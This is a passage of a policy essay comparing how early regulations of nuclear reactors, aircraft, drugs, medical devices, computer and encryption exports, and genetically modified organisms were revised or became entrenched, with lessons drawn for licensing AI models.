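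The July proposal would rewrite the older licensing routes themselves. Power Magazine counted 17 measures in it, including a new legal definition of "construction". When the NRC (2026) announced the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, acknowledged that the regulations had "not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs".

The first major change to the reactor rules under the order came in October 2026, 17 months after Trump signed it. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, developers may now reuse test data from reactors they have demonstrated for the Energy Department or the military. They must still show how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration. In November the NRC published new procedures for contested licensing cases, which set strict deadlines for completing hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026)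 calls these the most significant changes to such procedures since 2004.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so Trump could order the NRC to shrink its outside safety committee but not to abolish it. Congress created the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 1957, and Trump ordered the NRC to cut it to the legal minimum. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), a rule published on 17 November 2026 drops several of the committee's reviews, including those of licence renewals. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless serious objections arrive first. The committee will keep at least seven members; it recently had nine. The duty to get a licence is also in the statute, so the president could order the NRC to change what an applicant must prove, but not to stop requiring a licence.

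Whether these changes correct the rules or gut them depends on what replaces the old checks. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy bodies were among the sceptics of the October rule, and that opponents worried classified military data would escape civilian scrutiny. The NRC added a passage saying that safety standards stay the same. It is also losing staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that its most experienced people were leaving. They are the people best placed to notice if a relaxed rule is a mistake, so errors may take longer to discover just as the NRC changes nearly everything at once.

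### Was it the reactor or the rule that got stuck?

In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan explained the dominance of light-water reactors by increasing returns, as in Arthur's model, rather than by regulation. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines in the early 1950s because the reactors were compact and it wanted them quickly. The first full-scale American nuclear power station grew out of that programme, and in the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold utilities complete light-water plants at fixed prices, often at a loss. Engineers learned from each plant, and each sale made the next one easier. Rival designs never caught up, though some might have proved better with the same investment.

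The chronology supports Cowan. The 1956 regulations were mostly about procedure, and regulators added much of the detail specific to water-cooled reactors in the 1970s, after utilities had already committed to them. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design for American light-water technology in 1969, although no American regulation required it to. Light-water reactors would probably have won under almost any licensing rule, and regulators then wrote the rules to fit the reactors being built.

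Once the rule named the dominant design, it surely made the alternatives more expensive, though how much is hard to say. The NRC's predecessor licensed Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, in 1973. The NRC has now issued a construction permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, even though the company applied under the supposedly unsuitable Part 50. So the old rule was an obstacle, but a determined applicant could get past it. Part 53 removes the need for exemptions, but the technology may still not change, because a new rule cannot supply a sodium reactor with fuel factories, trained operators or decades of operating data.

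The reactor rule is a mixed example of entrenchment. It fit other designs poorly, and the NRC knew this by 1986. But for most of the next thirty years nobody tried very hard to change it, which looks more like neglect than entrenchment. When Congress insisted on a change, the work took seven years.

### Aircraft

Aircraft makers wanted regulation in the 1920s because passengers were nervous. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Commerce Department power to judge whether aircraft were fit to fly, and in March 1927 the department issued the first *type certificate*, for the Buhl Airster, a small biplane. A type certificate approves a design, so the maker can build any number of copies and inspectors need only check that each one matches the design.

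The system works well if manufacturers eventually replace each design with a new one rather than modifying the old one. The technical standards changed often over the following decades, so each new design met newer requirements. But manufacturers found they could keep modifying an approved design, and for most of the century a modified aircraft could generally keep meeting the original's standards. Cessna, for example, certified its 172 in 1955 and still sells it.

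In 2000 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now runs the system, reversed the default. A significantly changed aircraft must meet current standards unless the applicant shows that a standard concerns a part the change doesn't affect, or that compliance would be impractical or would add little safety. But these exceptions are broad. In 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to a certificate from 1967. It accepted that fully applying a newer standard for cockpit warnings would be impractical, partly because pilots of older 737s would have needed to learn a different system.

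Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that officials had reviewed the design changes piece by piece without properly assessing their effect on the whole aircraft. Congress passed a reform law in December 2020. It dealt mainly with the work that the FAA had delegated to Boeing, but it also set a two-year deadline after which new certificates would require a modern warning system. By December 2022, the deadline threatened two further versions of the MAX that airlines had already ordered but that were still unapproved. Congress lifted the deadline for them that month and asked for other safety improvements instead.

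The FAA rewrote its standards for small aircraft more cleanly. The old standards, Part 23, sorted aeroplanes largely by weight and engine type, as proxies for complexity and risk. Light aeroplanes had once been simple and slow, but companies then began to build light jets, which are fast, and to work on electric aeroplanes, for which requirements about fuel systems made little sense. An FAA study recommended a new approach in 2009, Congress ordered one in 2013 with a deadline of December 2015, and the new rule took effect in August 2017.

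The new Part 23 replaced many detailed instructions with statements of what an aeroplane must achieve, such as giving the pilot adequate warning of a stall. Engineers can show that a design meets these requirements by following technical standards that ASTM International, an industry body, writes and updates and the FAA accepts. This makes the details much faster to change. But in 2022, five years after the new rule took effect, the FAA decided that electric air taxis, which take off vertically and then fly on wings, should go through a special category rather than Part 23, even though the rule had been designed to accommodate new technology. The Government Accountability Office had also found in 2020 that the FAA had no proper measures of whether the new Part 23 was achieving its aims.

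### The ban on supersonic flight

In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying over the United States faster than Mach 1, the speed of sound, without special permission. An aircraft flying above that speed carries a shock wave with it, which people on the ground hear as a boom. According to FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency chose a speed limit because researchers could not identify a level of boom that the public would tolerate, and the technology for monitoring or controlling booms was too poor to enforce one. The agency said that it was targeting the boom, not speed itself, and foresaw that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

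The rule resembles Harold Cox's 1908 proposal, with a threshold of Mach 1 instead of fifteen miles an hour. In 1973, speed was a pretty good proxy for noise. It became a weaker one as engineers learned to shape aircraft to soften the shock, and to fly them at heights and speeds where the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards. In early 2025, Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft past Mach 1 and reported that no boom had reached the ground.

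The original rule let operators apply for special authorisation, but the FAA explains that this allows only research and test flights in isolated areas. So even a company that proved its aircraft was quiet had no right to sell tickets. The FAA reviewed supersonic rules between 1986 and 1994, but that work concerned noise around airports, and it withdrew the proposal for lack of research. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to show leadership on supersonic aircraft, and in 2021 the agency simplified the application form for test flights.

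The first challenge to the ban itself was another executive order, in June 2025. A year later the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a limit on the boom, measured as extra air pressure at the surface. Operators would have to show that their aircraft stay below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Public comments closed on 17 August 2026, and DLA Piper (2026) still described the prohibition as current law a week later. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) notes that the order calls for final noise standards by June 2027. The ban will have lasted at least 53 years, even though the regulators who wrote it had named the condition for replacing it.

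The ban on supersonic flight may not have been entrenched for all that time, because for decades there was no quiet supersonic aircraft for it to block. Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to stay in service for long, was loud, and it retired in 2003. But investors had little reason to fund a quiet aircraft that could not legally fly its best routes, so the lack of one is partly a result of the ban. The FAA's estimate of the savings from repeal leaves out this cost, because nobody can put a figure on airliners that no company designed. The estimated $2.4 million comes entirely from processing fewer flight authorisations.

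### Drugs

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The mixture killed more than 100 people. The company had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required it to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol, and it did not.

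Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. It required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and let them start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. This was notice before sale rather than a full licence. The drafters assumed that safety tests would reveal dangerous drugs, that officials could find the problem within a couple of months, and that doctors would work out for themselves which drugs were effective.

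By the 1950s companies were bringing out new drugs faster than doctors could judge them. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the industry in 1959, at first mainly about prices, but by the summer of 1962 his bill was in serious trouble. Then the *Washington Post* ran a story on thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day review period. Less than three months after the story ran, President Kennedy signed a law that required manufacturers to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug works, and required the FDA to explicitly approve it before sale.

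The 1962 drug law was an odd response to thalidomide. The old law had largely kept the drug off the American market, and the new requirement to prove efficacy would have done little to prevent birth defects. The new law did close a gap that had let the company give samples to more than a thousand American doctors as "research". But thalidomide mainly drew attention, which helped reformers pass a bill they had already written. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has also shown that FDA staff were weighing evidence of efficacy well before 1962, because they reasoned that nobody can call a risky drug safe without knowing what good it does. They had therefore already made part of the change by reinterpreting the old law.

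In 1962 Congress also applied the new standard to drugs that companies had introduced since 1938, a step it would fail to take for devices already on the market. Reviewing these old approvals took more than twenty years. By 1984 the FDA, with help from the National Academy of Sciences, had dealt with most of some 3,400 products and found about 1,000 ineffective.

The 1962 law also drew criticism quickly. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs a year had fallen by more than half, and that the cost to patients far exceeded what they saved on useless medicines. Others replied that the fall had begun before the law and that other countries had seen one too. The debate continued in journals for years, and Congress did not change the efficacy standard.

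AIDS changed that. Patients who expected to die within a couple of years could not wait for a trial that measured survival, and in October 1988 more than a thousand people protested by trying to shut down the FDA's headquarters. In December 1992, after four years of argument among activists and officials, the FDA created *accelerated approval*. For a serious illness, a company can win approval by showing an effect on an openly labeled proxy, such as a count of immune cells, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

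The weak part of accelerated approval has been checking afterwards that the drugs work. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal, and the FDA didn't get the drug off the market until 2023. At the end of 2022, Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which should shorten the delay.

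### Medical devices

The 1938 Act required no approval for devices, which at the time meant products such as crutches and quack electrical belts. By 1970, when a government committee recommended regulation, devices included pacemakers and artificial heart valves. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections and several deaths, came off the American market in 1974. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in May 1976.

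When Congress wrote the medical device law, thousands of types of device were already on sale, so it told the FDA to sort them into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest class would have to get *premarket approval*, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective. To be fair to newcomers, Congress let a company notify the FDA that its new device was "substantially equivalent" to one on sale before the law, and get the same treatment as that older device. Lawyers call this route 510(k), after its section in the statute.

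When Congress created the 510(k) route in 1976 for devices equivalent to those already on the market, it assumed that new devices would stay close to old ones. It also assumed that high-risk devices would use the route only temporarily, because the FDA would soon demand proper evidence for the old ones. Neither assumption held. In 1990 Congress wrote a definition of equivalence into the statute and told the FDA to finish dealing with the old high-risk devices. The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the FDA still had not finished, 33 years after the original law. It also found that about 31 per cent of the devices listed with the FDA in recent years had come through 510(k) and only about 1 per cent through premarket approval. Most of the rest were low-risk products exempt from review.

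A company can compare its device with one that was itself cleared by comparison, which creates chains of comparisons. Suppose each device keeps 95 per cent of the features of the one before. After twenty steps, the latest device would keep about 36 per cent of the original's features (0.95 to the twentieth power), even though each comparison looked reasonable. The FDA does ask for performance data when a difference raises new questions. But no step requires anyone to compare the latest device with the original, or to show that the original was any good.

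DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which metal rubs on metal, reached the American market through 510(k) without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after it failed in too many patients, with metal debris damaging the tissue around it. In 2013, Brent Ardaugh and two colleagues traced the chain of equivalence claims behind its clearance through 95 devices over more than five decades, including some that surgeons had stopped using.

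By then the FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, to review the 510(k) route. The institute concluded in July 2011 that the process can't reliably test safety and effectiveness, because it mostly compares a device with an older one that may never have been shown to be safe. It advised the FDA to put its effort into designing a replacement rather than keep patching the process. The FDA's head of devices, Jeffrey Shuren, replied almost immediately that the agency did not think it should abolish 510(k), and the agency kept it.

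Several of the mechanisms that protect existing rules helped preserve the 510(k) route. Companies had built their development plans around it, and the alternative was more expensive. In an industry-backed survey in 2010, the average cost of bringing a device to market was about $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through premarket approval. The FDA would have needed a much larger staff to give thousands of applications a year the fuller review. The Institute had recommended replacing the route but had not proposed an alternative. It also criticized the system because the data were too poor to tell how many unsafe devices the route let through, but that lack of evidence gave the system's defenders an easy answer.

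Of the four rules, 510(k) comes closest to being properly entrenched. A body chosen by the regulator found that the rule did not serve its stated purpose, and an attempt to replace it failed because replacement would have been costly. Critics complain that the route can't distinguish devices that work from those that don't. Defenders could fairly reply that it gets useful devices to patients quickly and that most of them work, but this doesn't answer the complaint.

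The rule has still changed in limited ways, though. In 1997 Congress opened a separate route for low-risk and moderate-risk devices that had no existing device to compare them to. The FDA required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips in 2016, and since 2019 it has let makers of some familiar devices meet set performance criteria instead of testing against an older product. It can also approve planned software changes in advance.

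### The four compared

| Regime | First rule | First major revision | Trigger | Fate by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 1954 Act: one approval to build, another to run | Combined licence, 1989 (35 years later) | Finished plants that could not open | Licence still compulsory. Three routes coexist, and the NRC is rewriting the older two |
| Aircraft | 1926 Act, with type certificates from 1927 | Current standards by default for significantly modified designs, 2000 (73 years after the first certificate) | Old designs escaping new safety standards | Certificate still compulsory. Small-aircraft rules rewritten in 2017; repeal of the 1973 supersonic ban proposed |
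| Drugs | 1938 Act: notice and evidence of safety | Proof of efficacy and positive approval, 1962 (24 years) | Thalidomide | Approval still compulsory. Faster route for serious illness since 1992 |
| Devices | 1976 Act: approval, or equivalence to an older device | Equivalence defined in statute, 1990 (14 years) | FDA's failure to finish the 1976 plan | Equivalence route still in use, with exceptions and side routes |

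The dates of the first major revisions depend on what counts as major. Aviation officials changed particular standards frequently, but took 73 years to change how they treated old designs.

These histories can be read as showing that the duty to seek approval lasts while its technical content changes. The table fits this reading well. Congress has not abolished any of the four duties, but applicants must now prove quite different things from what the first applicants did. If the same holds for AI models, a duty to test before release could easily remain in force after every test now in use has been replaced.

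The early rules changed in two different ways. In 1962 Congress replaced the old standard for drugs and made existing products meet the new one. More often, officials kept the old rule and added another route, as they did with the combined licence, Part 53, accelerated approval and the side routes for devices. Political scientists call this *layering*. It is easier than replacement because nobody who relies on the old rule loses anything, but it leaves the old rule's mistakes in place for everyone who still uses it. The 737 and the metal hip both reached the market through provisions that let new products inherit the legal status of old ones. How a rule treats products already on the market seems to have mattered more than how well its writers understood the technology. This is encouraging because lawmakers can decide how to treat existing products when they first write a rule.

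The other reading is that disasters tighten rules faster than evidence of cost loosens them. The intervals look striking:

| Change | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter: drug safety | Poisonings, autumn 1937 | Act, June 1938 | About 9 months |
| Tighter: drug efficacy | Thalidomide story, July 1962 | Act, October 1962 | Under 3 months |
| Tighter: reactor emergency plans | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | NRC rule, August 1980 | 17 months |
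| Tighter: aircraft certification | Second MAX crash, March 2019 | Act, December 2020 | 21 months |
| Looser: small aircraft | FAA study, 2009 | Rule in force, 2017 | 8 years |
| Looser: drugs for serious illness | Peltzman's study, 1973 | Accelerated approval, 1992 | 19 years |

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of disasters. Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933, and Kefauver had been campaigning for nearly three years before thalidomide became an issue in Washington. Measured from the start of the campaigns rather than from the deaths, tightening the rules also took years. Some disasters changed little. The failure of the metal hips led the FDA to close the easy route to market for that type of hip six years later, but the agency did not change the route itself.

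Rules can also be loosened quickly. The FDA took accelerated approval from proposal to final rule within eight months in 1992, and the 2025 order on reactors set off dozens of rule changes in little more than a year. In the drug case, officials were also responding to a disaster, because people with AIDS were dying for lack of treatment. People harmed by strict rules usually don't know it, but AIDS patients knew exactly which drugs they were waiting for. I suspect officials respond faster when a harm has identifiable victims, whether the response is to tighten rules or to loosen them. Excessive caution tends to cause harms without identifiable victims, which is why rules are often slower to loosen than to tighten.

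 ### How the choice of cases could mislead

All four regimes are famous partly because they survived. People who want AI licensing tend to mention the FDA and the FAA, and rarely mention licences that no longer exist. Vermeer (2024) acknowledges a similar selection problem in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, where he chose his four technologies, nuclear power among them, mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them.

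Airline route licensing is a good example of an early approval requirement that was later abolished completely. In 1938 Congress required airlines to get a certificate for each route they flew. An agency soon renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board decided who could fly where and at what price. It let in no new major airline in forty years. Economists pointed out that flights within California and Texas, which the Board did not control, cost far less than flights of similar length across state lines. This evidence was a large part of why Congress voted in 1978 to end the system, and the Board closed at the start of 1985. The evidence was persuasive because passengers could compare the fares themselves, which nobody can do for a supersonic airliner that doesn't exist.

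The cases are also all American, and the drug and device cases are not independent, because the same agency handles both. Europe did replace its device rules. After a French company was found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone, the European Union proposed a stricter regulation in 2012, adopted it in 2017 and applied it from 2021. It then had to extend the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028, because the bodies that certify them could not keep up and hospitals risked losing products they needed. Europe's experience shows that a rule like 510(k) can be replaced, but it also gives some support to those who feared that replacing it would be disruptive.

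Finally, officials can refuse approval under all four regimes. A company that only has to publish its test results has less to gain from easier requirements and less to lose from stricter ones, so a disclosure rule may not attract the campaigns that changed these regimes or the lobbying that protected parts of them.

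## What became of early rules tied to a technical limit or method?

Many early rules set a numerical limit, such as a top speed, or name a technique, such as a way of altering genes. Such rules appeal largely because inspectors can apply them without judging how dangerous anything is. But the number or technique suits the technology that existed when regulators wrote the rule. American officials raised their limit on computer exports seven times in eight years. In 1990 the European Union (then the European Community) defined a genetically modified organism by how it was made, and in 2026 a definition of that kind still determines which crops need approval.

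### Computer exports

In the 1990s American companies needed a licence to export powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China, where the machines might help to design nuclear weapons. From 1991 the government used an approximate measure of speed, *millions of theoretical operations per second* (MTOPS), as a rough guide to a computer's military usefulness. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), exporters had to work out how fast each processor could calculate, adjust for the length of the numbers it handled, and combine the results. *Export Controls* (1998), an audit by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, explains that a higher figure meant more raw speed but did not show how well a computer would do a particular job.

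| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Until February 1994 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Buyers in countries such as Russia and China |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | The same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | The same |
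| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) calculates that the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, which works out at one doubling every nine or ten months. Ordinary computers were catching up with the limit. The Arms Control Association reported that in 1999 a desktop with a current Intel chip managed about 1,300 MTOPS, and that Intel expected to sell chips above 5,000 the following year. By 2004, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000. If the 1996 limits had still applied, a Chinese office would have needed an American licence to buy many ordinary PCs.

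The limit could keep up with faster computers because the president could change it without Congress. HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) records the first announcement of a new supercomputer definition, set at 2,000 MTOPS, in September 1993. The Commerce Department published the rule five months later but lowered the figure to 1,500, the highest its negotiating partner would accept. The Bureau of Export Administration noted that the rule needed no formal comment period because it concerned military or foreign affairs.

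Congress slowed the process once. Companies had shipped computers to China and Russia without licences, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In November 1997 Congress made exporters notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries of concern. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* calls this the first roll-back in recent history of the relaxations. The president also had to justify each later increase to Congress, and a higher notification level took effect only after a waiting period, which was about 180 days in 1999 (Bureau of Export Administration, 1999).

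The notices let the government check some sales that the licence limit did not cover. Westin (2001) testified for GAO in *Export Controls* that exporters had filed 3,764 notices by September 2000. The Commerce Department asked for a full licence application in 204 of these cases, and 165 of those applications did not end in an approved licence, although some were just incomplete. In March 2001 the government raised the notification level to match the licence limit, which ended this routine check on smaller machines.

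The government revised the limit often but not always carefully. The January 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry coalition. The president's report to Congress listed ten companies that would be selling machines of about 190,000 MTOPS early that year, but only one was selling them when GAO contacted the companies in May. Machines at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the figure on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on what an adversary might do with the machines. The Commerce Department insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department admitted gaps in the justification but thought they made no difference, because a country could get the same power by linking small computers into a cluster.

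Clusters were a good reason to doubt the unit, MTOPS, as well as the limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Government experts and computer companies agreed that MTOPS was outdated and invalid, yet the government kept using it for more than five years. The 1997 Act required MTOPS for the notices, and the commerce secretary told GAO in 2002 that replacing the unit would take a new statute. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the Act's rules on computers.

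In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a new formula for computer performance to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, and the members accepted it unanimously. The Commerce Department adopted it on 24 April 2006 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The Bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains why the old formula was replaced. It overrated machines built from ordinary chips compared with true supercomputers. Some calculations also required a manufacturer's secrets, and even with those, experts could not always agree on the result.

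The new formula counts only arithmetic on long numbers, and multiplies the result by 0.9 for processors specialised for long lists of figures and by 0.3 for all others. It measures supercomputers better, but leaves out most of a cluster. Exporters add up all the processors in a machine with purpose-built connections, but count only the fastest single box in a cluster joined by ordinary network cable. By the Bureau of Industry and Security's figures, a Cray supercomputer with 4,096 processors scores about 6.4 units. The same number of equally fast processors, four to a box and joined by ordinary cable, scores 0.006, or about a thousandth as much. This sensibly avoids licensing boxes that anyone can buy, but it also means that officials gave up controlling total computing power and kept control of the machines they could still track.

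### Encryption exports

The same growth in computing power affected the American limits on exported encryption, but these limits capped how well a product could protect its user. An encryption key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s companies could readily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, which the intelligence agencies could break. The government treated stronger encryption as a munition.

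At the end of 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to get a user's key. In December 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit keys, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

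Hobbyists and academics had publicly shown that short keys were weak. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, won a contest by finding a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities, so at the same speed his machines might have needed 26 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

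Officials had wanted breakable keys, but these contests showed that criminals and foreign spies could break them too. Meanwhile, software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, and by 1999 a majority of the House had cosponsored a bill to lift most of the controls. The police and intelligence agencies had a strong interest in delaying the change and did slow it down, but the whole change still took just over three years.

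American export rules still use the 56-bit figure to decide which products count as controlled encryption, although for most of them the consequence is now paperwork. The government withdrew its earlier rule with a notice in the Federal Register, but this did not remove the code that programmers had written to comply with it. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys added for export versions in the 1990s.

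### Two ways of regulating altered genes

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Some feared creating a dangerous microbe by accident, and they paused certain experiments while they worked out precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines. These assigned each type of experiment a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and banned six types. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its funding.

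The NIH substantially loosened the guidelines in 1978, and in 1980 it moved most work with a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* to the lowest level of containment. By 1982 it had removed the outright bans. The agency had evidence for these changes. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded in 1977 that the weakened strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and researchers then tested the danger directly by putting viral DNA into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The agency rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary, and they remain in force, though much of their content has been replaced.

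Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but Congress passed none of them. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into law, the NIH would have needed congressional approval to act on the results of its mouse experiments.

The European Community legislated instead, adopting two directives in 1990, one on work in closed laboratories and one on releasing organisms into the environment. The EU replaced the release directive in 2001. Both versions define a genetically modified organism as one whose genes people have altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. The legislators exempted *mutagenesis*, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and then keep the plants with useful traits. Breeders had done this for decades, and nobody wanted to ban the resulting crops.

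Gene editing did not fit that scheme well. Since 2012 scientists have been able to use a tool called CRISPR to change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, and the result can be the same mutation that radiation might have produced by chance. A French farmers' union and its allies went to court to establish that such plants needed approval. On 25 July 2018 the European Court of Justice agreed, holding that all mutagenesis produces modified organisms and that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record. A plant with thousands of random mutations could therefore be sold without the approval that a plant with one deliberate change would need, even though a laboratory might not be able to tell how a small mutation was made. Drift usually narrows what a rule covers, but in this case the unchanged text came to cover a technique its drafters had never seen.

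Member governments asked the European Commission for a study in 2019. The Commission reported in April 2021 that the law was not fit for purpose for some of the new techniques, and proposed a regulation in July 2023. The European Parliament backed a version in February 2024. The governments took until March 2025 to agree on theirs, partly because they disagreed over patents on edited plants, and negotiators struck a deal in December 2025. The deal would exempt edited plants from most of the rules only if conventional breeding could also have produced them. The new regime applies two years after the regulation enters into force, so the old definition will govern edited crops until at least 2028. The Commission's proposal also replaced a named technique with a numerical limit of 20 genetic changes.

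The comparison between the NIH and the EU is a little unfair to the EU, because part of the contrast comes from what each rule covered. A microbe in a sealed room causes less worry than a crop in a field. The EU revised its own laboratory directive in 1998, eight years after adopting it. The NIH approved an outdoor test of altered bacteria in 1983, but a lawsuit helped delay the test until 1987.

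European law on gene-edited crops meets the test for entrenchment better than most, since the Commission admitted that the law fit these crops poorly and reform still took years. But many Europeans think the method used to make a crop matters in itself, whatever the risk. To them, and to the organic farmers who have built their standards on that view, the law was working as intended.

### Boilers, meat and the red flag

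Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is often mocked as an example of early regulation. It limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The members of Parliament who voted for it had in mind steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, which frightened horses and had already killed people. Railway companies and the horse trade also welcomed limits on their competitors' speed.

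Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878 and let the man walk just twenty yards ahead. In 1896 it exempted vehicles under three tons from the old rules and allowed them up to 14 miles an hour, which officials promptly cut to 12. The flag requirement had lasted 13 years, and the walking-pace limit lasted 31. Critics had mocked the speed limits since the 1870s.

A 2026 law-review note on California's Senate Bill 1047, a bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024, uses the Locomotive Act as a warning against regulating too hard and too early. The note also discusses two American cases in which early rules did too little. The first is steamboats, which Congress began to regulate in 1838 after a run of boiler explosions. The 1838 Act required local inspectors to ensure that boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable", but defined neither word. A fire on the *Henry Clay* killed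 at least seventy people in 1852, and 33 days later Congress passed a second Act with detailed tests for boilers. Enforcement stayed local and patchy, and in 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, blew up and killed over 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service with the power to write its own rules. The second case is the Meat Inspection Act of 1906, which the largest packers came to support once taxpayers agreed to pay for the inspectors.

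The author concludes from these histories that rules for a new technology succeed only with technical expertise, central oversight and some way of adapting. The steamboat case partly supports this. An agency that can write and rewrite precise rules avoids both the vagueness of the 1838 law and the excessive precision of the Locomotive Act. But the author is too generous in thinking that the 1871 reform settled the matter. The national inspection service passed the steamer *General Slocum* as safe in May 1904. The next month the ship burned in New York with rotten life jackets and useless fire hoses, and about a thousand people died.

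Meat inspection is a better example of a rule tied to a method than of industry influence. For decades federal inspectors judged each carcass by sight, touch and smell, which works for diseased animals but cannot detect harmful bacteria. The National Academy of Sciences recommended a more scientific system in 1985. The Agriculture Department adopted one in 1996, after contaminated hamburgers from one restaurant chain had killed four children. It then tried letting plant employees sort the carcasses while inspectors supervised. The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 an appeals court ruled that the 1906 Act required the inspectors to examine the carcasses themselves. The department had expertise and national authority and wanted to adapt, but it couldn't because Congress had written part of the method into the statute.

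The computer limits pose a different problem for the theory because GAO thought the results were poorly reasoned despite central oversight, expert advisers and constant adaptation.

### Why some rules moved and others stuck

How long a rule lasted depended a lot on who could change it. The clearest evidence comes from the computer controls, where the same officials and industry saw a number that the president could raise change within months, while a unit that Congress had put in a statute took years. The unit also took longer because dozens of countries needed to use the same one, and an expert committee had examined three alternatives without finding one that solved the problem of clusters. The genetic rules fit the same pattern. The NIH could rewrite its guidelines alone, whereas changing the EU's definition required a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament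 and a large majority of governments.

Rules are easier to correct when their errors are visible, but correction can still be slow. Anyone could compare a new PC with the export limit, and newspapers reported when an encryption key was broken. But everybody could also see a man walking in front of a steam engine, and Parliament still took 18 years after dropping the requirement that he carry a flag to let light vehicles travel without him. Companies also told the government about lost sales, but it might never learn that an exported computer had ended up in a weapons laboratory. In 2002 American officials had yet to complete more than 700 checks on exported computers, according to GAO, and the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

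Rules also tended to last longer when some group gained from delay. Railways, meat inspectors and organic farmers each had something to lose from a change, and the rules that suited them lasted longer. Hardly any business profited from keeping the computer limit low, while every manufacturer lost by it, and that limit changed fastest. The encryption limits are an exception, since the intelligence agencies wanted to keep them and lost anyway. A rich industry and a majority of the House opposed the agencies, and the president could decide the matter without a new statute.

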